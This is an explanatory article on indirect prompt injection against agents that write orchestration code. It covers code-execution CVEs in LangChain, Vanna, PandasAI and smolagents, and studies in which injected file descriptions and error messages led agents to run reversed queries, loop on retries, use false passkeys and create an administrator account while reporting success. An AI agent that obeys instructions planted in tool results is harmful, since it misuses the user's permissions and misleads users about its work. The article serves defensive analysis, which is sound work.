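# Prompt injection through tool results in agents that write their own orchestration code

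## How agents write orchestration code, and where tool results enter it

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of the people who run or depend on the software that uses it. With a chatbot, the damage may be limited to a misleading answer. An agent is a language model with access to tools that search files, query databases or send messages. It can do more harm than a chatbot because its output triggers those tools.

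Some agents now write a short program for each task, called *orchestration code*, which calls tools or other agents and handles what they return. Anything a tool returns, including an error message, is a *tool result*. Tool results often contain text written by people the user has never met, such as the author of a web page or the sender of an invoice. In these agents, that text can change the next program the model writes, run as code inside the current program, or give a correct program a false value to act on.

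### Tool calls and the agent loop

A language model produces text and runs nothing itself. In the scheme described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema that formally defines the arguments it takes. To call a tool, the model outputs a request with the tool's name and arguments in JSON, a common data format. The application runs the tool and sends the output back to the model, together with the conversation so far. Developers call this cycle the agent loop, and it repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer instead of a tool request.

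*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex appends each tool's output to the existing prompt and queries the model again, so each new prompt begins with the entire previous one. A model's *context* is the text it is given when it produces its next output. By the middle of a task, the context holds the developer's rules, the user's request and every tool result so far in a single sequence. The parts are labeled. OpenAI's interface ranks messages by role, with the system's at the top, while in Anthropic's, the application returns tool results inside a message that has the user's role. But the model itself has to apply these labels, and no separate mechanism stops it from treating a sentence in a tool result as an instruction.

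Many tools come from outside the agent's own software. In November 2024, Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call tools on outside servers. It was meant to spare developers from maintaining a separate connector for each data source, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits.

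Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool can return free text or structured data that follows a schema published by the server. When a tool fails while running, the agent's client should pass the error message to the model so that the model can correct itself and try again. Error messages therefore routinely enter the model's context. The specification recommends validating results before the model receives them, but it does not define what makes free text valid.

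### From single calls to programs

Making one tool call per turn becomes clumsy when a task has many steps. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a manager who wants to know which of 20 team members overspent their travel budget. A model that calls tools one at a time requests each person's expenses separately and gets back 50 to 100 line items per person. More than 2,000 items enter the context, and the model has to add them up by reading them.

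Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* that agents act by writing Python. In their system, CodeAct, a loop can apply the same tools to every input, and a variable can hold one tool's output until another tool needs it. The result or error from running the code goes back to the model as an observation, and the model can revise its code in response. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tool calls, and code gave the best success rate for 12 of the models. The strongest, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, compared with 53.7% with plain-text requests and 52.4% with JSON. Most of the open models solved fewer than one task in twenty in any format, so the models that benefited were those that could already program.

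Companies then built this approach into products. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare released Code Mode, which presents MCP tools to the model as a programming interface. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai guessed that models handle this better because they have seen a lot of real code in training and only a few contrived tool calls. Anthropic released programmatic tool calling that November. In OpenAI's equivalent, described in its *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes JavaScript. Vaughan's *Programmatic Tool Calling* covered it in July 2026 as a feature of GPT-5.6. In the dynamic workflows of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program can also call other agents.

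*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the common four-step pattern as it applies to MCP. First, the agent finds the tools relevant to the request. Second, the model writes one program for the whole task. Third, the program runs in a separate environment, usually a *sandbox*, which limits the files, networks and functions it can reach. Fourth, the final result goes back to the model, which checks it against the request. If the program failed or the result is inadequate, the model reads the details, then writes and runs a new program, up to some limit on retries. Intermediate results stay in the execution environment unless the program outputs them, whereas in the plain agent loop every result enters the context, whether or not it is needed there.

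*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen et al., August 2026) tested 14 models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released since November 2024. Each model worked through 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a standard benchmark of tool calling, once with JSON requests and once by writing a Python script. A fixed scoring program checked that the model had made every required call with the right arguments. Eleven of the 14 models scored at least as high with scripts as with JSON, and GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra each gained 10.6 percentage points with scripts.

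The average over all 14 models nevertheless favours JSON slightly, at 78.6% to 77.0% for scripts. This is because three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, kept writing `\n` instead of an actual line break, which broke any script longer than one line. For the other eleven models, the averages are 78.0% with JSON and 82.3% with scripts.

The difference is clearer on large jobs. When a task required many independent calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 made all of them in JSON for up to 70 calls, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and it failed entirely at 100. Its scripts still made every call at 100, since a loop is no harder to write for 100 items than for ten. GPT-5.6-Sol had no trouble with 100 JSON calls, however, so the limit seems to depend on the model rather than on JSON itself. Scripts used more tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for) than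 JSON below about 26 calls, and fewer above that. On chains of dependent calls, scripts were also faster for 13 of the 14 models, often taking about half the time.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge a large limitation in all these scores, which is that the tools were stand-ins that repeated their arguments and returned no real data. The comparison measures how well models write calls, but gives little evidence of how their programs handle tool results, the stage where prompt injection happens. Anthropic reported figures from work with real results, and there the reduction in token use is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. Average use on complex research tasks fell by 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, while the score on an internal test of knowledge retrieval rose from 25.6% to 28.5%.

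### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Early researchers on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. In *direct prompt injection*, the user gives the model a malicious instruction, typically to get around its restrictions or to extract the instructions its developer gave it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks in which someone else writes the instruction, and the agent reads it in content it encounters while working for an innocent user. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat assistant, code-completion tools and test applications of their own.

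| | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The person typing to the model | An outsider who can write to something the agent will read |
| What the user sees | The whole instruction, since the user wrote it | Often nothing; the text may be invisible on a page or sit in one record among thousands |
| When the text arrives | With the request | During the task, when a tool returns it |
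| Whose permissions the attack abuses | The attacker's own access to the software | The innocent user's access to files, accounts and messages |

The boundary is blurred when an outsider tricks a user into pasting hostile text into a chat. Greshake and colleagues count this as a way to deliver an indirect injection, although the user enters the text.

The permissions are much of the reason indirect injection is hard to stop. An access control on a mail tool checks whether the user may send mail. The user may, so the message goes out, and the control has worked as designed. Felendler and colleagues likewise observe that in MCP, text in a tool result can steer an agent without violating any surface-level access control.

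Greshake and colleagues also compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. The comparison was mostly an analogy for chat assistants in 2023, but it is close to literal for agents that write and run programs, and the details of those programs start to matter.

### Three effects in one program

Take a harmless variation on Anthropic's travel-budget task. A finance assistant asks an agent to find out which of 20 engineers went over the travel limit last quarter and to notify their manager. One expense record came in with a hotel's invoice, and its free-text note holds whatever the hotel typed. Call that note `OUTSIDER_TEXT`. The company does not count costs that it approved beforehand, and it wants to know which project each expense belongs to, so the model writes this:

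```
# in one record, r.note = OUTSIDER_TEXT

 1  limit = get_travel_limit("Q3")
 2  over = []
 3  for person in get_team_members("engineering"):      # 20 people
 4      spent, details = 0, []
 5      for r in get_expenses(person.id, "Q3"):
 6          if has_approval_number(r.note): continue    # value corruption
 7          project = run_query("project for " + r.note)  # code injection
 8          spent = spent + r.amount
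 9          details.add(project, r.note)
10      if spent > limit:
11          over.add(person.name, spent, details)
12  notify_manager(over)
13  print(over)                        # influence on code generation
```

*Influence on code generation* occurs when a tool result enters the model's context and changes the program it writes next. Here it can begin at line 13. If the employee with the hotel bill is over the limit, the print statement returns the note to the model along with the names and totals. If the finance assistant then asks for a reminder to each person on the list, the model writes a second program with the hotel's note in its context. That program may contain a call that only the hotel wanted, and it would still be valid code and run without errors.

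Anthropic's own script for the travel-budget task prints only names, sums and limits. A script like that normally keeps the note out of the model's context. But if a tool fails on the hotel's record and quotes the note in its error message, the note enters the context just as the model is about to write a replacement program. Felendler and colleagues therefore treat exception messages, like ordinary tool output, as attacker-controlled. The model may also have looked at some records before writing any code, to learn what fields they have. OpenAI advises developers to use direct calls for a tool whose results have no predictable shape, so that the model can inspect the results.

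*Code injection* occurs when a running program treats part of a tool result as code, a command or a query. Line 7 allows this because it joins a fixed phrase to the note and sends the database a single string, with nothing to separate the model's text from the hotel's. If the note contains characters with a special meaning in the query language, the database may process part of the note as a query. A program that passes the note to a command line, or to a function that evaluates text as code, has the same problem. This can happen even if no model reads the note. Programmers have known about the flaw for decades, and in ordinary software they can find the faulty line and fix it once. An agent writes a new program for every task, so the same flaw can recur, and often nobody reviews the program before it runs.

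*Value corruption* occurs when a correct program branches or acts on a false value from a tool. Line 6 skips any expense whose note contains an approval number. If the hotel types something in the format of an approval number into the note, the program leaves the bill out of the total, the employee appears to be under the limit, and the manager isn't notified. The program follows the company's rule, none of the note runs as code, and the model is never involved. The same could happen at line 8 if the amount also comes from the hotel's invoice.

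Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish between a tool output influencing a decision and justifying it. This helps separate influence on code generation from value corruption, though in both a piece of text leads to a wrong action. A hotel's note should not shape the reminder program at all, so any influence it has there is illegitimate, whether or not the note is true. At line 6 the note is supposed to decide the matter, because the rule requires the program to consult it, and the only thing wrong is that the approval number is false.

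For the same reason, no single fix prevents all three effects. Influence on code generation requires the text to reach the model that writes the program. Keeping the note from that model would not change how lines 6 and 7 run, because they handle the note inside the program. Code injection requires a line that treats data as a command. If line 7 were repaired, the note could still leave the program through line 13 and still satisfy the test at line 6. Neither repair would prevent value corruption. That requires knowing who wrote the approval number and whether that person had the authority to approve anything, which the note cannot establish because the hotel wrote all of it.

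The effects also differ in how easy they are to detect. Someone reading the second program has a fair chance of noticing a call that does not belong. Code injection may show up as an odd query in the database's log. After value corruption, the program, the log and the output all look normal, so somebody would have to check the approval number against the company's own records to find the mistake.

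## Early frameworks that ran model-written code directly

Before agents wrote programs to coordinate their tools, simpler software ran code that a model had written. In 2023 and 2024, several popular frameworks (libraries for building applications on language models) sent a user's question to a model, got back Python or a SQL database query, and ran it inside the application. The code had the same access as the application, including its files, network connection and passwords. Anyone who could steer the model's answer could therefore run code on the application's server, which security researchers call remote code execution.

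### LangChain, Vanna.AI and PandasAI

The LangChain library's math chain answered questions that needed calculation. It put the user's question into a prompt template for generating Python code, ran the model's reply with `exec`, which runs any string as Python code, and returned the result. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* explains that this was safe only if the template led the model to write nothing but math. A user could request different code, and the interpreter would run it without restriction.

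MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the official record of this vulnerability, lists LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 as vulnerable and rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10. LangChain fixed the flaw by version 0.0.141, replacing `exec` with NumExpr, a library that evaluates mathematical formulas. NVIDIA found the same pattern in two other LangChain components, one that wrote SQL queries and one that wrote web requests. LangChain later removed all three components from its core library.

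Vanna.AI translates questions into SQL, runs the query and, by default, draws a chart of the result. The security company JFrog expected to find a flaw in the SQL step but found one in the charting step, according to its report *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024). To draw a chart, the library sent the model a second request containing the user's question, the SQL query and a description of the result's columns, then ran the returned Python with `exec`. A question could therefore influence the chart code as well as the query. The US government's National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2024-5565*, confirms that the default setting exposed applications to arbitrary Python code. Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to safer deployment, and JFrog's *JFSA-2024-001034449* (2024) lists no fixed version.

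PandasAI also turns questions about data into Python or SQL, but it had some defences, such as blocking certain imports and listing what the code could use. NVIDIA's researchers got past them, as reported in CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025). The flaw, CVE-2024-12366, affected versions up to 2.4.3 and let an attacker run code with the same access as the PandasAI process. SinaptikAI, the company behind the library, added a security setting with three levels (standard, advanced and none) and released a separate sandbox. As with Vanna, much of the fix depended on the developers using the library.

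### How common the flaw was

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, searched for this design systematically. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts from functions that run code, such as `exec`, and traces the chain of callers back through a framework's source to a function that application developers use directly. It found 51 such chains in 11 frameworks. After checking the chains by hand, the researchers reported 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. Auto-GPT was the only framework with none. It ran generated code in a separate container, though other researchers had earlier found a way to escape it.

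The team then collected 51 web applications that used these frameworks or appeared to, 24 with public source code and 27 without. A model can invent plausible output for code that never ran, so they first asked each application for results that a model could hardly guess, such as the hash of a random string. Next they tried to get it to run system commands. This worked on 16 applications, and another allowed SQL injection. On 14 of them, the researchers could take lasting control of the server.

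Liu and colleagues chose applications they thought were likely to be vulnerable, so the one-in-three success rate doesn't apply to AI applications in general. But few of the 34 applications that withstood the attacks did so because of good security. Thirteen didn't work properly and ten couldn't run code. Only two had identifiable protection against hostile code, and both ran code in the user's browser instead of on the server. The attacks succeeded on 14 of the 24 applications with public source code and 3 of the other 27, partly because the researchers could read the public code to plan their attacks and partly because many of the others never ran code.

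Some frameworks had accidental protection. PandasAI wrapped each question in a long template, and a short hostile request inside it often failed to change the model's output. Researchers got past this by rewording the request, so the template was not a reliable defense.

The underlying combination persisted after these versions. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that 37% of the GitHub vulnerability advisories it examined combined prompt manipulation, weak handling of the model's output and the authority to execute something.

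### From the user's question to a database row

Most of these attacks were direct prompt injection. In the study by Liu and colleagues, attackers could exploit 17 of the 20 framework vulnerabilities through the user's prompt. Two others required the application to load a hostile file, and one required a request to the framework's API. In the official descriptions of the math chain, Vanna and PandasAI flaws, the attacker is also someone who can submit a question.

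A person who runs the math chain on a laptop and types every question faces no attacker. A company that opens such a component to the public puts itself and its other customers at risk, because an attacker who controls the server can steal the customers' data or alter the answers they get. Restricting the application to trusted staff removes much of the danger.

That restriction helps much less if the same text arrives in a database row or on a web page. The attacker no longer needs an account, because a trusted employee can set off the attack by asking an ordinary question, even on a laptop. A filter that checks only the employee's question misses the attack because the question is harmless. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* describes how one piece of hostile text, stored in a database that an application searches for background material, can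 enter the prompts of all the application's users.

Injected text still has to reach a model that is about to write code, and the early designs often prevented this. The math chain wrote its program from the question alone. Vanna's chart request described the query result's columns but left out the row contents, so an injected instruction in a row would not have reached the model at that step. Injected text can reach the model when an agent reads its results and then writes another program.

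Vulnerability databases classify most of these flaws as injection or code injection, but the path differs from the one at line 7 of the expense program, where the hotel's note goes straight into a database query. In the math chain, a model read the hostile text and then wrote the harmful code. If the text had come from a tool, this would have been a case of influence on code generation, and `exec` would have determined how much damage the resulting program could do.

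### Evaluating strings

The oldest advice is never to pass untrusted text to `exec` or to `eval`, which evaluates a string as a Python expression. An agent that writes orchestration code cannot follow this completely, because something has to run the model's program. But that program rarely has a good reason to evaluate a tool result as code, and an application that needs only one kind of answer can often do without general code. *Hardening LLM-based Applications* (2025), which summarizes later advice from NVIDIA, recommends replacing `exec` and `eval` with safe mappings. For example, the model might answer with the word "sum" and a list of numbers, and the application would look up "sum" in a fixed table and run its own addition code.

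LangChain's repair of the math chain went in this direction by replacing programs with formulas, which can do far less. But NumExpr, the library that evaluated the formulas, used `eval` internally. LangChain 0.0.245 again allowed arbitrary code execution, through NumExpr's `evaluate` function, according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023). LangChain released a patch in version 0.0.308 and made NumExpr optional. NumExpr's developers noticed that many projects were using the library on text from users, so they added a filter that rejects certain characters and most access to object attributes, according to NumExpr's *Release Notes*.

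In October 2023, six months after the first CVE record, LangChain added a symbolic math component to its experimental package, using a function from another library, SymPy, that also calls `eval`. GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) lists the resulting flaw in versions 0.1.17 through 0.3.0. Searching LangChain's own code for `exec` and `eval` would have missed both later flaws, because the dangerous call was inside a library. Anyone who replaces `eval` therefore has to check how the replacement works as well as what it is for.

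### Parameterized queries in the expense example

With a parameterized query, the program sends the database query text that has placeholders for the values, and supplies the values separately. The database determines the query's structure from the text and treats each value as data, whatever it contains. NVIDIA recommends that calls to external services use parameters "at all times" and run with as few permissions as possible.

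In the expense program, line 7 joined the hotel's note to a fixed phrase. The repaired line passes them separately:

```
 7  project = run_query("project for ?", [r.note])
```

The database now treats any special query-language characters in the note as ordinary text, which stops code injection at line 7. It looks for a matching project, probably finds none, and returns an empty result.

It does not stop influence on code generation, because line 13 can still print the note for the model to read. It also does not stop value corruption, because a false approval number makes line 6 skip the record before the program reaches line 7. Even at line 7, a parameter would pass a false value to the database in the same way as a true one.

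Since the model writes a new program for each task, it may also go back to joining strings next time. Taking the choice away from the model is more reliable. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents* argues that generated Python should do little more than call tools and handle logic, arithmetic and text, and that developers should write specific, constrained tools for databases and other services. Here, a tool called `find_project` could take a note and run a query that a programmer wrote and tested once. The generated program could not send its own queries to the database.

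Parameters are less useful when the model writes the entire query, as in LangChain's SQL component. If hostile text causes the model to query the wrong table, the query can be correctly parameterized and still return data the user should not see. The remaining protection is to limit what any query can do by using a database account that can only read the tables the task needs.

### Allowed syntax, allowed imports and restricted interpreters

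When an application must run general code, it can block parts of the language. A checker first turns the program into a syntax tree, which shows each operation and what it applies to. It then rejects any operation or import not on a list of permitted ones. A restricted interpreter goes further and executes the tree's operations itself, checking each step.

Such a list is only as safe as what it permits. An analysis tool has to permit Pandas, Python's main library for tabular data, but Pandas can also read and write files. Liu and colleagues escaped PandasAI's restrictions in versions 0.8.0 and 0.8.1, and NVIDIA's researchers got past the restrictions in later versions. The documentation of asteval, a library that evaluates Python expressions from a syntax tree, claims only that it avoids "all of the exploits we know about".

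Agents that write orchestration code had the same weakness. In smolagents, a Hugging Face library, a model writes Python that calls tools. By default, the library ran this code on the user's own machine in a custom interpreter. According to Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation*, the interpreter executed the code's syntax tree one operation at a time and refused any import the developer had not authorized. In July 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-5120* recorded that version 1.14.0 did not adequately restrict what code could do through permitted modules and functions, so an attacker could escape the interpreter and run code on the host. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.17.0.

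Another gap soon appeared in the same interpreter. GCVE's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) attributes it to incomplete checks on Python's special attributes, which give access to the internals of objects, and lists versions before 1.21.0 as affected. The record notes that an attacker needs prompt injection to exploit the flaw, since the agent has to write the malicious code. By version 1.26.0, Hugging Face's *Python code executors* stated that the local interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and advised developers to run untrusted code in a separate, remote environment.

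Even a restricted interpreter with no gaps would block only forbidden operations, such as opening files. If the hotel's note led the model to write a reminder program with an extra call that sent an unwanted message, the interpreter would run that call because it uses a permitted tool and permitted syntax.

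## A 2026 experiment comparing single tool calls with generated programs

An attacker may still be able to misuse permitted operations when forbidden ones are blocked. In February 2026, Felendler and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel published an experiment comparing an agent that calls MCP tools one at a time with an agent that writes a program to call them. They compared the agents first on speed and quality, then under attack. All four attacks succeeded against the agent that writes programs, and none required a program to escape its sandbox.

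### Two designs for the same tools

The single-call agent follows what Felendler and colleagues call the context-coupled design, in which the descriptions of all connected tools are in the model's context before the user makes a request. The program-writing agent is context-decoupled. After receiving a request, it searches a directory of servers and loads only the definitions it needs. If the user wants summary statistics for a CSV file of several gigabytes, for example, it finds a file-system server and ignores the rest. The model then writes one script for the whole job and gets back only the answer.

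"Decoupled" slightly overstates the separation, because outside text still reaches the model at two other points in this cycle. During discovery, the model receives the names and descriptions of files and tools. After a failure, it receives the exception (the error the program raised), often verbatim, before it writes a replacement.

Other systems also show error messages to the model. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), models write programs in a language called Spell, and when a program fails, the prompt for its replacement includes the error message. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose model often responded to raw errors by apologizing instead of trying again, so the developers added instructions for recovering from the error to the context. Developers want agents to act on errors, which helps an attacker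 who can write part of an error message.

### What the programs save

To measure the savings, the researchers used MCP-Bench, which tests agents on real MCP servers. Running all 28 of its servers would have cost too much, so they picked ten, including a unit converter, a mathematics server, Wikipedia and Reddit. Of the 34 tasks, 20 used a single server (two tasks per server), ten needed two servers and four needed three. Both agents attempted every task with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Three judges built on GPT-4o scored how well the agent planned, chose its tools, filled in their arguments and fulfilled the task.

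Generated programs used fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns than single tool calls with every model and every group of servers. The single-call agent often needed dozens of turns for a task that the program-writing agent finished in one. Programs also saved more tokens on tasks that involved more servers. A few program runs took unusually long, mostly because the agent was searching for tools.

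Felendler and colleagues present these results in charts and give no percentages. For a sense of scale, programs cut token use by 70% to 90% in a similar comparison by Rai (2026, *Beyond Plain MCP*), which used 42 simulated tools and three open-weight models. Two of the models also completed clearly more tasks with programs, and the third did about as well either way.

The judges gave the two agents similar quality scores on most tasks. The program-writing agent scored lower on some three-server tasks, typically because the model had left out a branch the task turned out to need. The single-call agent could adjust after seeing a result, but a model that writes a program has to choose the branches before it sees any results.

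This rigidity is a weakness on open-ended work such as summarizing Reddit threads, but it also offers some protection. A hostile sentence in a tool result cannot add a call to a program that is already running, unless the program executes the sentence as code. To get a different program written, an attacker has to influence the model before it writes the first program or wait until it writes another.

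### Sixteen threat classes

For the security half of the study, Felendler and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls all text that enters from outside: user input, file and tool names, tool descriptions, tool outputs and exceptions. They also assumed that the agent's own software is not malicious and that the attacker starts with no control over the sandbox. They then analyzed the system with MAESTRO, a threat-analysis framework for AI agents that divides a system into seven layers, and identified 16 threat classes, which fall into five phases.

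| Phase | Classes | What happens | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool discovery | 2 | Names and descriptions mislead the model about the task or the tools | Influence on code generation |
| Code generation | 2 | Retrieved text or an exception leads the model to write a harmful program | Influence on code generation |
| Execution | 3 | The program runs part of a tool's output as code, or builds a shell command or query from it | Code injection |
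| Return of results | 3 | False values, malformed responses or false permissions mislead later decisions | Value corruption |
| Runtime impact | 6 | The program does damage, such as leaking data or exhausting memory | Any of the three |

Six of the 16 classes, the runtime ones, describe damage that follows a successful attack. Only the other ten are ways to attack the agent, so the total overstates the attack surface. Some of those ten, including misleading tool descriptions, also exist without generated programs. Unlike tool results, tool descriptions reach the model before any tool has run, but they affect the program in the same way.

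### Four attacks on a door-access database

The researchers built an MCP server for a database of people and the doors they may open. Its tools could inspect the database's structure, run queries, manage the connection, add users and grant access. In each test, the researchers changed only the part the attacker was assumed to control and kept the agent, the task and the other tools the same. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran an unintended query, got stuck rewriting its program, used a tool to make unauthorized changes, or returned a wrong answer while reporting success. They ran the tests with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

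**A misleading file description.** The user asked who had access to door C. During discovery, the agent found a file whose description contained an instruction to reverse the user's condition. With that description in its context, the model wrote a query for records of every door except C. The query ran without an error, and the agent reported that it had completed the task. This is a simple case of influence on code generation. A sandbox would not stop the program, because the program is permitted to read those records.

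**Contradictory tool descriptions.** The connection tool's description required the agent to refresh the session immediately after connecting. Refreshing cancelled the connection, so every program that followed the description failed at its next step. The model then wrote another program that followed the same description. Felendler and colleagues report that this went on indefinitely, which seems to contradict their own account of the cycle, where regeneration stops at a retry limit. With a limit in place, the model would write a few failing programs and the user would get no answer. The terminal coding agent that adds advice to errors has such a limit and gives up on an error after three failed recoveries.

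*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related attack on coding agents with no step limit. Hostile error messages specified a number of retries, and agents that complied used more than 2,000 times as many tokens as they needed for the same task without the attack.

The user asked which doors Emma could open. The program passed her name to a lookup tool, which returned the passkey of a different employee, John. The program put this passkey into a correctly written query and received a list of the doors John could open. Someone inspecting the program would find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake was in the value it passed from the lookup tool to the query.

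**An error message changed the next program.** The user asked again about door C. The database inspection tool returned correct information and then raised an exception, as it did on every call. The exception contained an instruction to create an administrator account with full access. The agent put the exception into the model's context, and the replacement program created the account and granted the access before it ran the user's query. Both calls used tools the agent was allowed to use.

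An attacker who ran the entire server could have created that account without the agent's help. The fourth attack therefore matters most where the attacker controls only one tool, or only some text that a legitimate tool repeats in its errors. The hotel in the travel-expense example controls only such text, because the expense tool may quote the hotel's note in an error.

### What the tests establish

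The four tests cover less of the threat list than their labels suggest. Felendler and colleagues put the passkey test in the class where tool output reshapes a command or query, but it is a case of value corruption, because the passkey only supplied a wrong value and left the query's structure unchanged. A parameterized query would not have prevented this.

They classify the fourth test as corrupted authorization data, which they define as false roles or permissions in a tool's response. But the attack they describe passes through an exception into the next program, and they have a separate class for such attacks.

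Judged by outcome, three of the four tests show influence on code generation, one shows value corruption, and none shows code injection. An appendix table nevertheless lists as empirically tested the layer that covers dangerous imports and evaluating strings as code. There is still a strong case for taking those threats seriously, but it comes from the history of frameworks that used `exec`, not from these four tests.

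The strength of the evidence is also hard to judge. The researchers report consistent success rates across GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they give neither the rates nor the number of trials per attack, so a reader can conclude that the attacks are possible but not how often they worked. They take the agreement between the two models as a sign that the problem lies in the architecture rather than in any particular model. Two models from one company, released about a year apart, are weak evidence for that, and OpenAI has since replaced both with several newer generations.

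### Whether single-call agents escape the last two attacks

Felendler and colleagues mark the first two attacks as affecting both designs and the last two as specific to generated programs. They argue that the fourth belongs in the second group because a single-call agent treats an exception as feedback that it cannot execute. They describe no runs in which a single-call agent received the same false passkey or exception and was unharmed.

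The passkey attack would also work on an agent that makes single tool calls, which would look up Emma's passkey, receive John's and copy it into the next call. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how readily agents accept false values from ordinary tool calls in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They altered the results of three kinds of tool and tested 14 models. When the false value was plausible, agents repeated it in their final answer 68.0% of the time for web search, 40.1% for summaries by another model and 35.5% for the output of a code executor. Even on search questions that a model had answered correctly without any tool, the false result replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time.

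The same experiment suggests one disadvantage of generated programs. When the search results contained an unrelated value, such as 11 as the name of Germany's chancellor, agents accepted it only 12.6% of the time. A model that reads each result can reject such a value, but a generated program can pass it from one call to the next without any model seeing it, unless the program includes a check. This would not have mattered in the passkey test, since John's passkey looks as plausible as Emma's.

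The claim about errors is even weaker, because the MCP specification's rule that tool errors go back to the model applies to single calls as much as to programs. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested how much the wording of an error changes what single-call agents do. Its agents used five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, and could only call tools.

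In one set of trials, a login had expired and the agent had a tool for logging in again. When the error gave only the cause, the agents recovered 82% of the time on average. When it also suggested a terminal command, which the agents could not run, recovery fell to 45%. GPT-6 Astra fell from 75% to 6%, usually because it stopped and left the user to fix the problem. An error that recommended the wrong tool lowered average recovery only to 81%. All of these errors imitated non-malicious ones, so the figures do not measure attacks. But they show that error text steers agents that never write a program, and that newer models are not necessarily harder to steer.

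Fu and colleagues tested the hostile case, in which an attacker controls a service that a coding agent has to use. The service returned errors with instructions hidden among the diagnostics. The agents ran commands and read the output as they worked, rather than writing one orchestration program for the whole task. Across ten attacks, four programming languages and five models, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 2,845 of 3,000 trials.

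The researchers also placed identical text in three different locations, to find out whether the error channel itself made a difference:

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A static file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log relevant to the task | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error caused by the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Agents evidently give text far more weight when it appears to explain why their last step failed. This supports Felendler and colleagues' claim that exceptions are dangerous, but undermines their claim that the danger exists only in generated programs.

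Programs do allow more to happen before anyone can object. A single-call agent that followed the hostile exception would have to request the new account and the door access in separate calls, each with a name and arguments that the client could show to the user. A replacement program can do both in one run. *DADL* (2026), which proposes a language for describing tools to agents, notes that software can check an ordinary MCP call against the tool's schema before running it, while checking a generated program beforehand requires analyzing code. Approval screens that expect one tool per request also stop working as intended, because the client receives only a request to execute a script.

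### Inspecting the code before it runs

Felendler and colleagues propose defenses for before, during and after the program's run. The first is an automatic code inspection that rejects the program if it contains evaluated strings, dangerous imports or signs of injected or disguised code. This is useful against code injection, but like the similar syntax checks in earlier frameworks, it depends on which operations are permitted.

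The inspection would do little against the four demonstrated attacks. The reversed query is an ordinary query, and the program that created an administrator is a short series of permitted calls. To catch that program, the inspection would have to compare it with the request and notice that a question about existing records gives no reason to add a user. The researchers recommend strict lists of allowed capabilities and a fresh inspection of every regenerated program. A single fixed list would not be enough, though, because another user may have a good reason to ask for a new account.

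While the program runs, the researchers rely on isolation, time limits, resource limits and monitoring. A sandbox's protection depends on what the sandbox contains, and they acknowledge that isolation does not stop attacks that use only permitted capabilities. The usual time limit on a single program would not stop the endless rewriting, because each program fails quickly. The limit has to cover all the attempts together.

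### Screening by a second model

The remaining defense is a separate language model that acts as a judge at two points. Before the main model writes any code, the judge receives the user's request along with the file names, directory structure and tool descriptions that the agent has discovered. It looks for text that reads like an instruction where there should be only a description. If it finds any, the agent stops and alerts the user. After the program runs, the judge examines the result and any exception before the main model sees them. It blocks any result that does not fit the request and any text that contains instructions.

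Felendler and colleagues report that their defenses together blocked every demonstrated attack in every trial. They do not break this down by defense, but their descriptions suggest where each attack could have been stopped:

| Attack | Code inspection | Isolation | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description that reverses a query | No, the query is valid | No | Yes, if it recognizes the instruction |
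| Contradictory tool descriptions | No | Only with a limit on all attempts together | Perhaps, though the text resembles a normal usage note |
| False passkey | No | No | Only if it can check the passkey elsewhere |
| Error that changes the next program | Only if it compares the calls with the request | No, the tools are permitted | Yes, if it recognizes the instruction |

The passkey result is puzzling. The judge decides whether the returned answer fits the question, and a list of doors fits a question about doors. Without a trustworthy record of Emma's passkey, the judge has no obvious way to tell that the list is John's. The researchers don't explain how the judge detected the attack.

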